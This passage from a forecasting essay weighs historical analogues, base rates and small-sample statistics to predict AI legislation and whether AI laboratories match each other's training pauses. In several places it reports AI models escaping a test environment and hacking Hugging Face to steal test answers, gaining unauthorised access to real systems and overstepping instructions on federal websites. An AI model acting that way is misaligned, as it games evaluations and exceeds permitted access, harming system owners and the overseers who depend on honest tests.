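| Three Mile Island and Equifax count as statutes | 7 of 10 | 68% | 66% |
| Financial crisis starts in March 2008 | 4 of 10 | 41% | 49% |
| Deadline of 18 months instead of 24 | 3 of 10 | 32% | 39% |

As with the PHP flaws, the choice and coding of cases mattered more than the similarity ratings. Adding the second group of cases lowered the weighted forecast by 33 points, and decisions about coding and deadlines moved it by up to 14 points.

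A political expert would also expect a statute to be more likely if the president favoured AI legislation, but the ratings barely reflect this. Reversing the scores for presidential support raises the forecast only from 53% to 54%. The effect probably exists, but ten cases are too few to show it. A statute passed in half of the cases where the president was supportive, and Barack Obama's support was not enough to produce one after Sandy Hook.

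A bigger weakness is that the list was drawn up to contain five successes and five failures, so the 50% partly reflects that choice. A written inclusion rule would help. DeLeo and colleagues measure political attention by counting mentions in the *Congressional Record*. Before looking up what Congress did, an administrator could include every disaster that passed a set number of mentions in its first month. That would add hurricanes, plane crashes and many events that few people now remember.

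Some of the new cases would also be hard to code. Congress reorganised the federal emergency agency 13 months after Hurricane Katrina, but Balleisen and colleagues suggest that the hurricane may have produced no significant regulatory change. The law bound a government body rather than an industry, so whether it counts would depend on which version of the question is used.

### The attack on Hugging Face

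AI may already have had its own focusing event. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, report that some experts had expected regulation to need a "Three Mile Island for AI", and ask whether this was it. The record above gives less reason to expect regulation than that comparison suggests.

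The attack killed nobody, so it would not trigger the question about a disaster with 50 deaths. It still helps show how Congress behaves under pressure. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). President Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Everett and Gold, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), judged the window to act before the November elections "essentially shut".

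The policy stream has since gained serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that were under consideration in early December, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Public opinion looks favourable too. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. However, polls in early 2013 found about the same support for background checks on all gun buyers, and the Senate blocked a narrower version that April.

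The Hugging Face attack does not yet count as a "no", because its 24 months run until July 2028. But bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The executive branch has moved much faster. In April 2026, the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials before any disaster had happened. In early June, Trump ordered a voluntary testing process for such models. Later that week, the government put export controls on Mythos and a related model, which forced Anthropic to switch both models off for two weeks. By December, a White House body called the SI Force had told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

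Regulators also acted in several of the "no" cases. After Deepwater Horizon, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling and wrote new safety rules. After Cambridge Analytica, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion. A better forecast would therefore distinguish three outcomes: a statute, binding executive action alone, and neither. "Neither" would probably be the least likely after a deadly AI disaster. Executive action is easier to reverse than a statute, so the difference matters to anyone planning beyond the next election.

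A law's content can also surprise people. One argument in *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post, is that a disaster may increase demand for AI, for example to defend against cyberattacks. Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the attack by praising unrestricted open models, because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked legitimate security work. A law that paid for AI defences would put no new duties on developers, so the forecasting question should explicitly exclude it.

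### Bans and delays in AI law

The European Union (EU) has already passed a law in response to an AI scandal. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, created sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale. European legislators then added a ban on "nudification" apps to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, and the ban has applied since 2 December. The law changed about seven months after the scandal, slightly faster than it did after the sulfanilamide crisis.

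As in 1938, legislators were already considering a bill. The European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus amendment in November 2025, mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Legislators could add a ban to it instead of drafting a new law. The ban also had few opponents, since hardly anyone defends software that makes fake nude images of strangers. Rules for the most advanced models would face much stronger resistance.

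The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Most of these duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Commission's stated reason was that technical standards were not ready. Wilkinson and colleagues see the delay as part of a wider European retreat, driven by industry pressure, worries about growth and fear of an American backlash. The amendment banned a product and gave many other AI companies at least another year to comply, much as the American law passed after the Equifax breach helped consumers while loosening bank rules.

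The two largest American school districts moved to restrict generative AI without action by a legislature. Education Week reported in September 2026 that New York City had banned elementary and middle school students from using it, and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. Neither decision seems to have followed a single disaster, which fits Kingdon's account of problems that build up through complaints and statistics. Both restrict users rather than developers. They show that local officials can act quickly when they can decide alone, but they are little evidence of how quickly Congress would act.

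There is a reasonable argument for giving recent cases more weight, since they involve the same technology, many of the same companies and politicians who are still in office. The American list also offers fragile evidence of a change over time, with statutes after four of the five events before 2000 but only one of the five since. The September 11 attacks, the collapse of Enron, a deadly outbreak from contaminated steroid injections in 2012 and the Uvalde school shooting in 2022 all led to federal statutes within 15 months, and adding them raises the recent figure to five of nine.

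Giving a recent case extra weight also makes the forecast more sensitive to how that case is coded. Suppose the EU amendment joins the ten American cases with a rating of 6. If it counts as a statute, the forecast rises from 53% to 57%, or to 61% with double weight. If a forecaster decides that the delays outweigh the ban and counts it as a failure, the forecast falls to 48%, or to 44% with double weight. Doubling the weight therefore widens the gap between the two forecasts from about 9 percentage points to about 17.

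None of the AI cases followed an accident with mass deaths, which is also a limit that no weighting can fix. Older disasters are still the better guide to whether Congress would pass a statute after such an accident. The recent AI cases are more useful for details such as how quickly a president would act alone and whether legislators would attach concessions to industry.

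## Forecasting competition and restraint among AI laboratories

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each decides how fast to go partly by watching the others. Of all the questions about AI governance, whether these companies will hold back is the most like the conflicts in Green and Armstrong's trial, because a forecaster can name the few parties involved and describe their interests in two pages. A federal statute, by contrast, depends on 535 members of Congress and a president.

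The trial's pay dispute is an imperfect match for competition among AI companies. The nurses and managers had to negotiate a settlement, whereas AI companies mostly react to each other's announcements, and American competition law limits what they can agree to in private.

### Arms races, space races and patent races

After 1945 the great powers had a brief chance to avoid a nuclear arms race. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose work Hatz summarises, study the period from 1944 to 1951. Governments then seriously considered giving an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The physicist Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt during the war, and the Baruch Plan later brought the idea to the United Nations. Support faded as the Cold War set in. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame fears for national sovereignty, domestic politics and excessive secrecy.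 They think such secrecy makes organisations deliberate badly and destroys trust.

The two sides also disagreed about who should move first. The United States meant to keep its bombs until inspections were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The analogous forecast for AI is that a laboratory won't match a rival's restraint if it can't check that the rival has stopped, or if stopping would leave it permanently behind.

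Barnhart (2022), also in Hatz's review, uses the space race to show how prestige drives competition. Prestige can keep a race going even when one side offers to share the achievement. In September 1963, President Kennedy proposed a joint expedition to the Moon, but it never took place.

However, what earns prestige can change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues that AI companies can compete to be responsible, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon take an interest in it. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an obvious stake in the conclusion. But if he is right, a rival might quickly match another company's pause to avoid looking careless.

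In a patent race, the first to finish takes most of the reward. Stafford and colleagues (2022) built a mathematical model that combines this feature with the logic of an arms race. According to Hatz, they find that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, and that investment in safety can increase the overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. If AI development resembles a patent race, a close rival will keep training while the leader pauses, since the pause is the rival's best chance to overtake.

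The three comparisons therefore differ most on laboratories that are nearly level. They also differ on whether sharing safety research helps. Amodei expects rivals to adopt published safety methods, which would reduce the risk from everyone's models. The model by Stafford and colleagues suggests that laboratories would use some of the benefit to move faster. Sharing can also be difficult in practice. Ding (2024) finds that countries needed more trust to share more complex nuclear safety technologies, because explaining them could expose secrets about their weapons.

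Many scholars reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole. According to Hatz, their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Better AI in one country's hospitals doesn't make its rival less safe, as missiles would. They accept that the wider competition, which they tend to call a "technology race", could include an arms race in military AI. The distinction matters to forecasters because AI companies have customers who can switch to a rival, unlike superpowers in an arms race.

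### Five attempts at restraint

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for the pause: its models' attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking.

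A forecaster that day could have asked whether a rival would announce a comparable pause within 90 days. "Comparable" could mean stopping some training of unreleased models for at least two weeks, for safety or security reasons. Five past attempts at restraint could serve as analogues.

- **Secrecy about fission (1939).** In February, the physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, asked Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris not to publish results that could help someone build an atomic bomb. Joliot's team published in March, and the New York physicists gave up and published in April. American physicists did keep fission papers out of journals from 1940, and Hatz cites a study by Grace (2015) that calls Szilard's success limited or ambiguous at best. Within 90 days, the answer was no.
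- **Nuclear tests (1958–61).** The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing. It had just finished a series of tests, and the United States was about to start one. President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests 144 days later, on 22 August, so the answer is no.
- **Recombinant DNA (1974–75).** The pause in genetics that ended at the Asilomar conference began in July 1974, when eleven American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Other researchers complied, so this is a yes.
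- **Influenza (2012).** Two rival teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets. In January 2012 they and other researchers, 39 people in all, announced a 60-day pause, which lasted a year. This is also a yes, although the rivals signed the same letter and neither went first.
- **Open letter on AI (2023).** In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched a new AI company that July.

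The next table gives each case illustrative ratings on four features, with up to two points for each feature that resembles the situation on 18 August 2026. On that date, there were only a few leading laboratories, the commercial stakes were enormous, outsiders had no way to verify a pause, and government pressure was moderate. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noted on 19 August that the White House planned to vet leading models before release, but that no formal agreement to slow down existed.

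| Case | Number of parties | Commercial stakes | Verifiability | Government pressure | Rating out of 8 | Matched within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| Nuclear tests | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
| Recombinant DNA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Influenza | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 2023 open letter | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 | No |

The original rule uses the outcome of the closest analogue, the 2023 letter, so its forecast is no comparable pause. The pooled formula weights each case by its rating divided by 8, which gives the two "yes" cases a combined weight of 0.625 out of 2.125. After adding one pseudo-case split evenly between the two outcomes, the probability of a comparable pause is (0.625 + 0.5) / (2.125 + 1), or 36%.

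Each row after the first in the next table makes one change to that forecast.

| Choice | Probability of a comparable pause |
|---|---|
| All five cases as rated | 36% |
| Nuclear tests counted from Eisenhower's offer | 44% |
| 2023 letter left out | 50% |
| 2023 letter and influenza pause left out | 40% |

The Soviet Union carried out its last tests in early November 1958, 73 days after Eisenhower's offer, and then stopped testing for almost three years. A forecaster who treats Eisenhower as the first mover would therefore reclassify the 1958 case as a success.

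The 2023 letter has by far the highest similarity rating, but the question is how a rival responds after a laboratory has paused, and in 2023 no laboratory had paused. Similarity ratings don't measure whether a case fits the question, so the inclusion rule has to exclude cases that don't. A strict rule would also exclude the influenza pause, because the rivals acted together.

### What the laboratories did

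Anthropic announced changes to its own practices on 31 August, 13 days after OpenAI did. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. The question resolved "yes", so the 36% forecast has a Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

Anthropic was probably not responding to OpenAI, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's own problems. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported another, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed a pause of several weeks, which may well have started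 before OpenAI's announcement. Even if OpenAI's example didn't cause the pause, it might have made Anthropic more willing to talk about it.

The two companies also faced the same pressure from their staff. More than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories had signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan writes that some people in the industry saw both pauses as a direct result of the letter. None of the five analogues would have helped a forecaster predict similar accidents at two rivals within weeks of each other.

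On 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Endorsing an essay requires little of a laboratory, so a forecaster should not count it as a pause.

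Another test came on 25 September, when OpenAI announced a further pause in training hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) later dated this pause from 20 September to 1 October.

On 30 November, 66 days after the announcement, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable successors. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address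 security*, quotes Amodei as saying he might extend the pretraining delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

This time Amodei said that no incident had prompted the six-week pause in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause could therefore use up nearly half of a three-month lead. One commenter on the post pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn, which would have reduced the ground Anthropic lost by pausing. If so, one company's pause can make another's more likely even if neither intends to reciprocate.

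Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The Soviet announcement of March 1958 raised the same doubt. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which may eventually let them settle such questions.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the wording.

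| What counts as "yes" within 90 days | After 18 August | After 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| A rival announces a pause or delay in training | Yes, after 13 days | Yes, after 66 days |
| It does so without citing an incident of its own | No known case | Yes, after 66 days |
| At least two rivals do so, for any reason | No known case | No known case by early December |

The wording also has to specify whether holding back a finished model counts. On 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems told the Associated Press (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, according to Amodei (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). A company that delays a release can keep training the model's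 successor, so a delay is a much weaker form of restraint than pausing training.

None of the five analogues involved a company that had paused, which was an obvious gap. At least two such cases exist. After one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018, Uber stopped its road tests, Toyota paused its own two days later, and Nvidia followed within another week. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and within three days Amazon and Microsoft had suspended sales to police. Adding these cases, with ratings of 4 for the cars and 5 for facial recognition, raises the forecast from 36% to 53%. They are easier to think of once the outcome is known, but requiring at least some commercial cases would have been sensible even on 18 August.

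None of this helps much in predicting whether a Chinese laboratory would match an American pause. Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than that lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.

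The 1958 case offers some support for this plan, since negotiations and a long halt in testing followed a unilateral Soviet announcement that Washington distrusted. But the Soviet Union abruptly ended the halt in September 1961 with a large series of tests. President Trump has also ruled out the plan's first step for now. In September 2026 he agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

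### Antitrust law and the scientific analogues

On 18 September, six days after the four leaders endorsed a slower pace, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claimed that these public endorsements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and subscribers could argue that slower progress gives them a worse product.

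The subscribers may struggle to show that any agreement existed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that such a case cannot proceed on similar behaviour by competitors alone and needs facts that suggest an agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI each had its own reason to pause in August. Three endorsements of one essay within nine hours look more coordinated, but publicly agreeing with an essay doesn't commit anyone to act.

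Good intentions might not protect an agreement among the companies from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence.

Antitrust risk weakens the recombinant DNA and influenza cases as analogues. The scientists in those cases wrote joint letters, named the experiments to postpone and met to decide when work could restart. They were mostly academics who competed for discoveries and grants rather than customers, so they had little reason to fear an antitrust suit. AI companies would take a legal risk by doing the same. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, and the Associated Press reports that he asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks.

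A forecaster could allow for this by halving the weight of the two scientific cases, but that lowers the forecast for August from 36% to 29% and would have made it less accurate. A rival can announce its own pause without an agreement, so antitrust law does little to prevent the outcome in the question. It would seriously hinder a joint pause with shared rules and a common end date, so the scientific cases deserve very little weight in forecasting one.

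Altman was already interested in something closer to a joint pause. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that at a staff meeting in early September he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI has also said that it will develop voluntary standards with other laboratories "with or without government support". The lawsuit does not seem to have stopped anyone from speaking publicly. Lotz reports that on 30 November, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, which proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI systems should become.

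The legal position could change. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in November that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Clear guidance would make the scientific cases more relevant again, and an administrator should then redo the ratings.

### Acting out the race

Because so few parties are involved, a forecaster could have people role-play the laboratories instead of looking for analogues. This method, called simulated interaction, was the most accurate in the conflict experiments.

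People already play games about AI races, though mainly to learn from them. In *Intelligence Rising*, players take the roles of governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe patterns that facilitators noticed over 43 games in four years. Races tended to destabilise the game world. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to keep robust. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

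These exercises are weak evidence about what real laboratories will do. The facilitators summarised what they had seen, and nobody scored the games against later events. The designers also decide how much a lead is worth and how likely a disaster is, and those choices alone can produce a race. Players may be more reckless than executives because nothing real is at stake, or more cautious because they signed up for an exercise about AI risk.

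A simulation for the August question would need a narrower design. Four or five people could play the heads of the leading laboratories and a White House official, each with a page on their position and a copy of OpenAI's announcement. Each of the three rounds could represent 30 days. To respect antitrust law, the laboratories would communicate only through public statements. If a rival announced a pause in 12 of 20 groups, the forecast would be 60%. The administrator could run another 20 groups without OpenAI's announcement to estimate how much the announcement mattered, which is hard to do with analogues.

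Such a simulation would have had trouble with private information. The public knew about Anthropic's incidents by 18 August, but not that it had paused training, or was about to. A player given only the published facts would have had to decide whether to pause, when the real company may already have paused and been deciding only whether to announce it. The administrator could give some groups a role sheet on which the pause had already begun, then weight the results by how likely that seemed.

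## What a shortage of comparable cases does to a forecast

The forecast about rival laboratories used five analogues, and the one about a federal statute used ten. Pools that small leave a wide range of possible answers even if every case is relevant. In the statute example, five of the ten cases were successes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 81% for the true rate. The cases are also hand-picked, related to each other and out of date to varying degrees, so the real uncertainty is larger.

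### When an outcome is missing from the record

Suppose that a forecaster finds five comparable crises and no government banned the technology in any of them. It is tempting to conclude that bans almost never happen. But if governments actually banned the technology in 45% of such crises, a run of five without a ban would still occur about 5% of the time, because 0.55⁵ is 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 45%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the general formula for small medical trials:

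1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of cases, none of which had the outcome.

| Cases without the outcome | 95% upper bound on its rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Many people use the shortcut 3/*n*, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30. For five cases, it would give 60%.

To get from an upper bound to a single probability, the forecaster needs a prior, an assumption about the rate made before looking at the cases. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary case with the outcome and one without, so none in five becomes one in seven, or 14%. Adding half a case of each instead gives 0.5 in six, or 8%. The next table compares these with two other priors.

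| Prior | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No imaginary cases | 0% | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| One pseudo-case, split evenly | 8% | 25% | 1% | 21% |
| Laplace's rule | 14% | 29% | 2% | 21% |
| Ten imaginary cases with a 5% rate | 3% | 10% | 1% | 18% |

With ten occurrences in 50 cases, the prior hardly matters. With none in five, it determines the forecast.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that the supposedly neutral priors are unrealistic here because they put half their weight on rates above 50%. They recommend a prior that reflects what the forecaster knows. In their example, an old contrast agent for medical scans causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in 167. The shortcut gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent, 12 times the known risk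 of the old one. A prior based on the old agent's record gives an estimate of 0.022%.

They also warn against using the upper bound as a way to be cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound for false alarms gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using a prior based on medical advice, so the cautious-looking number made the illness seem less likely. In AI governance, a high estimate of how often governments act after accidents looks cautious to a company preparing for regulation, but it is reckless for anyone counting on the government to step in.

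An informed prior is the best remedy when something like the old contrast agent exists. AI often has no such predecessor, and its short history also makes the result of Laplace's rule depend on the unit of time. If a new kind of AI agent has been on sale for a year without a fatal accident, the rule gives a 33% chance of one in the next year when the forecaster counts in years, and 48% when the forecaster counts in months. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found "severe problems" with using the rule to forecast when AI would match people at most tasks. He replaced it with rules that make the forecaster choose the starting probability and how quickly to revise it. The assumptions are then explicit, but the forecast still depends heavily on them. Inputs that Davidson considered plausible gave anything from a 1% to an 18% chance that AI would reach that level by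 2036.

### How many cases a weighted pool contains

Similarity ratings make a small pool smaller, because a forecast that depends mostly on one case contains little more information than that case. Survey statisticians have a measure for this, devised by Leslie Kish. *weightflow* (2026), a paper on survey software, gives it in a form that simplifies to

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

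The Telco Takeover ratings of 8, 4 and 3 give an effective sample size of 15² / (64 + 16 + 9), or about 2.5 cases. Squaring the ratings to favour close analogues reduces it to 1.8, and using only the closest reduces it to one. The five laboratory cases have an effective sample size of 3.9.

The effective number of cases is better than the raw count for calculating an upper bound. If five cases without the outcome have ratings of 9, 2, 2, 2 and 2, they count as about three cases, and the bound rises from 45% to roughly 63%.

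The measure captures only how uneven the ratings are, so ten poor analogues all rated 2 count as ten full cases. An administrator should therefore publish the ratings as well. The measure also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcomes, as *balance* (2023), a paper on another survey package, points out. That assumption fails if experts rate cases highly because of how they ended, which is one more reason to hide the outcomes from the raters where possible.

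### One event in many classes

A larger pool of cases would help, but someone would have to decide which cases belong in it, because an AI disaster in 2027 would fit several comparison classes. Among the ten disasters and scandals in the statute example, Congress passed a law after one of the five since 2000, after all three for which a bill was well advanced, and after neither of the two data scandals. The base rate could therefore be 20%, 100% or 0%, depending on the class.

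Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that other informative theories of probability have their own versions of it, although it is usually considered a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. He thinks part of the problem disappears if a probability is always relative to some description of the event. On this view, a statute has no single true probability, only a probability given some fact, such as that a bill is pending or that the harm was digital. The forecaster still has to choose which description to act on.

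Cheng (2009), discussed in a University of Kent blog post, proposes that courts choose between classes using a statistical score called Akaike's Information Criterion. A classification scores better the more closely it fits the data and worse the more complex it is. For the ten disasters, separating those with a well-advanced bill from the rest scores better than treating all ten alike. That split may be right, but ten cases can be split in dozens of ways, and some split will fit well by chance. Insurers and hospitals are in a better position because they make thousands of predictions and can check which of two conflicting classifications was right.

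When there are few cases, choosing the class by cause is probably better than choosing it by fit. *RiskLens* (2026), a study of how to apply past AI incidents to new products, suggests asking which circumstances made a failure possible, whether they are present now and what would prevent a similar result. A forecaster can then justify including a case without relying on its outcome. This method won't help if the theory about the cause is wrong.

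A wider class of cases reduces the effect of chance, but the cases may be less relevant. Goodwin and Wright (2010), in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, note that the number of terrorist attacks of all kinds in a year is easier to predict than the number of kidnappings in a week. For an outcome with a true rate near 30%, a base rate from five cases will typically be off by about 20 percentage points through chance alone, and one from 50 cases by about six. The 50 looser cases will give the better estimate on average unless their true rate differs from the target's by more than about 19 points. This margin is large, which suggests that forecasters with only a handful of close analogues should usually widen the class.

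Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. Each domain's forecast is an average of its own record and the record of all the domains together, and the weight on its own record is

*n* / (*n* + *b*)

Here *n* is the number of cases in the domain, and *b* is larger when the domains resemble each other. *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) uses a formula of this kind to forecast demand on airline routes. The forecast for a busy route stays close to that route's own average, the forecast for a quiet route moves towards the network average, and a route with no sales still gets a forecast above zero.

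Suppose that 30% of disasters in aviation, medicine, oil and other industries led to a statute, and that AI has had two disasters and no statute. If *b* is 8, AI's own record gets a weight of 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, and the forecast is 24%. With 40 AI disasters and no statute, the weight would be 83% and the forecast 5%. The administrator can estimate *b* from how much the industries differ, but this requires several cases from each of several industries. Partial pooling also assumes that AI is one more industry of the same general kind. If politicians treat AI unlike anything before it, the average of other industries will pull the forecast in the wrong direction.

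### Memorable cases

Collecting more cases does not help if people choose them partly for how they ended. *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) illustrates the problem with tests on 0.3% of a population in which 1% of people are infected. If infected people are 5% more likely than others to get tested, the results are about as informative as a random sample of 40,000, but if they are 65% more likely, the equivalent sample falls to 242.

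Selection is probably much stronger than that in a pool of analogues. Suppose that 20% of disasters lead to a law, but people are four times as likely to recall the ones that did. Half of the cases they list will then have led to a law. Asking more people for more cases would make the 50% estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 20%.

The best remedy is still a written inclusion rule. If the pool has to come from memory, the administrator can at least correct for selection by dividing the odds by a plausible estimate of how many times more likely memorable cases are to appear. A rate of 50% in the pool, or odds of 1 to 1, falls to 33% if memorable cases are twice as likely to appear and to 20% if they are four times as likely. Nobody knows the right figure, so the correction mainly shows how much the forecast depends on people's memories.

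### Cases that share a cause

The formulas so far treat each case as separate evidence, but historical cases often influence each other. Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 by amending the drug law it had passed after the sulfanilamide deaths. The 2023 open letter on AI cited the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers had drawn up at the same conference centre where geneticists met in 1975. An earlier case can also make a later one less likely to follow the same course, as the treaties adopted after Chernobyl did for Fukushima.

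CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for survey statisticians, explains that grouping of this kind usually lowers the effective sample size. For groups of equal size, the standard formula is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. Ten cases in two groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, amount to 3.3 independent cases. If the outcomes in each group always match, they amount to two.

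A forecaster with ten cases can't estimate the correlation between them but can check how much it might matter. Giving the two drug disasters half weight each lowers the statute forecast from 53% to 47%. Leaving out one group of related cases at a time is another good check. Neither method will reveal a connection the forecaster doesn't know about.

### Old cases and new models

AI changes so fast that evidence can go out of date within months. For example, professional forecasters had a large lead over the best bots on Metaculus, but it disappeared in about a year.

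Giving older cases less weight, the obvious response, quickly reduces the effective number of cases. Suppose one comparable case has occurred every year for 20 years. If a case loses half its weight every five years, the 20 cases amount to about 13 equally weighted cases. If it loses half every year, they amount to three, and if it loses half every six months, fewer than two.

Borrowing from other domains can replace some of the information this discards. Bai and Chu (2025), in *When Does Pooling Pay?*, tested the idea on more than 19,000 records of products that sell irregularly, from five public datasets. On the two datasets where shared information helped most, removing it made forecasts 5% and 12% worse when the product's own history was shortest, but only about 1% worse with the full history. AI governance forecasts may gain less, because these are the most favourable results and they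 come from thousands of similar products.

Forecasters can also judge separately how outdated each part of an analogue is. Congress still passes laws in much the same way as in 1990, so a disaster from that time can help predict a Senate vote even if it is a poor guide to how fast a harm would spread. *RiskLens* points out a different problem, which is that a collection of incidents can keep growing while leaving out a distinction that affects which of them apply. If no one has recorded whether the attackers in past cases used AI, adding another hundred cases without that information won't show how much AI use matters.

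### Outcomes without precedent

None of these adjustments can provide an example of an outcome that has never happened. The pseudo-case only keeps the probability of such an outcome above zero.

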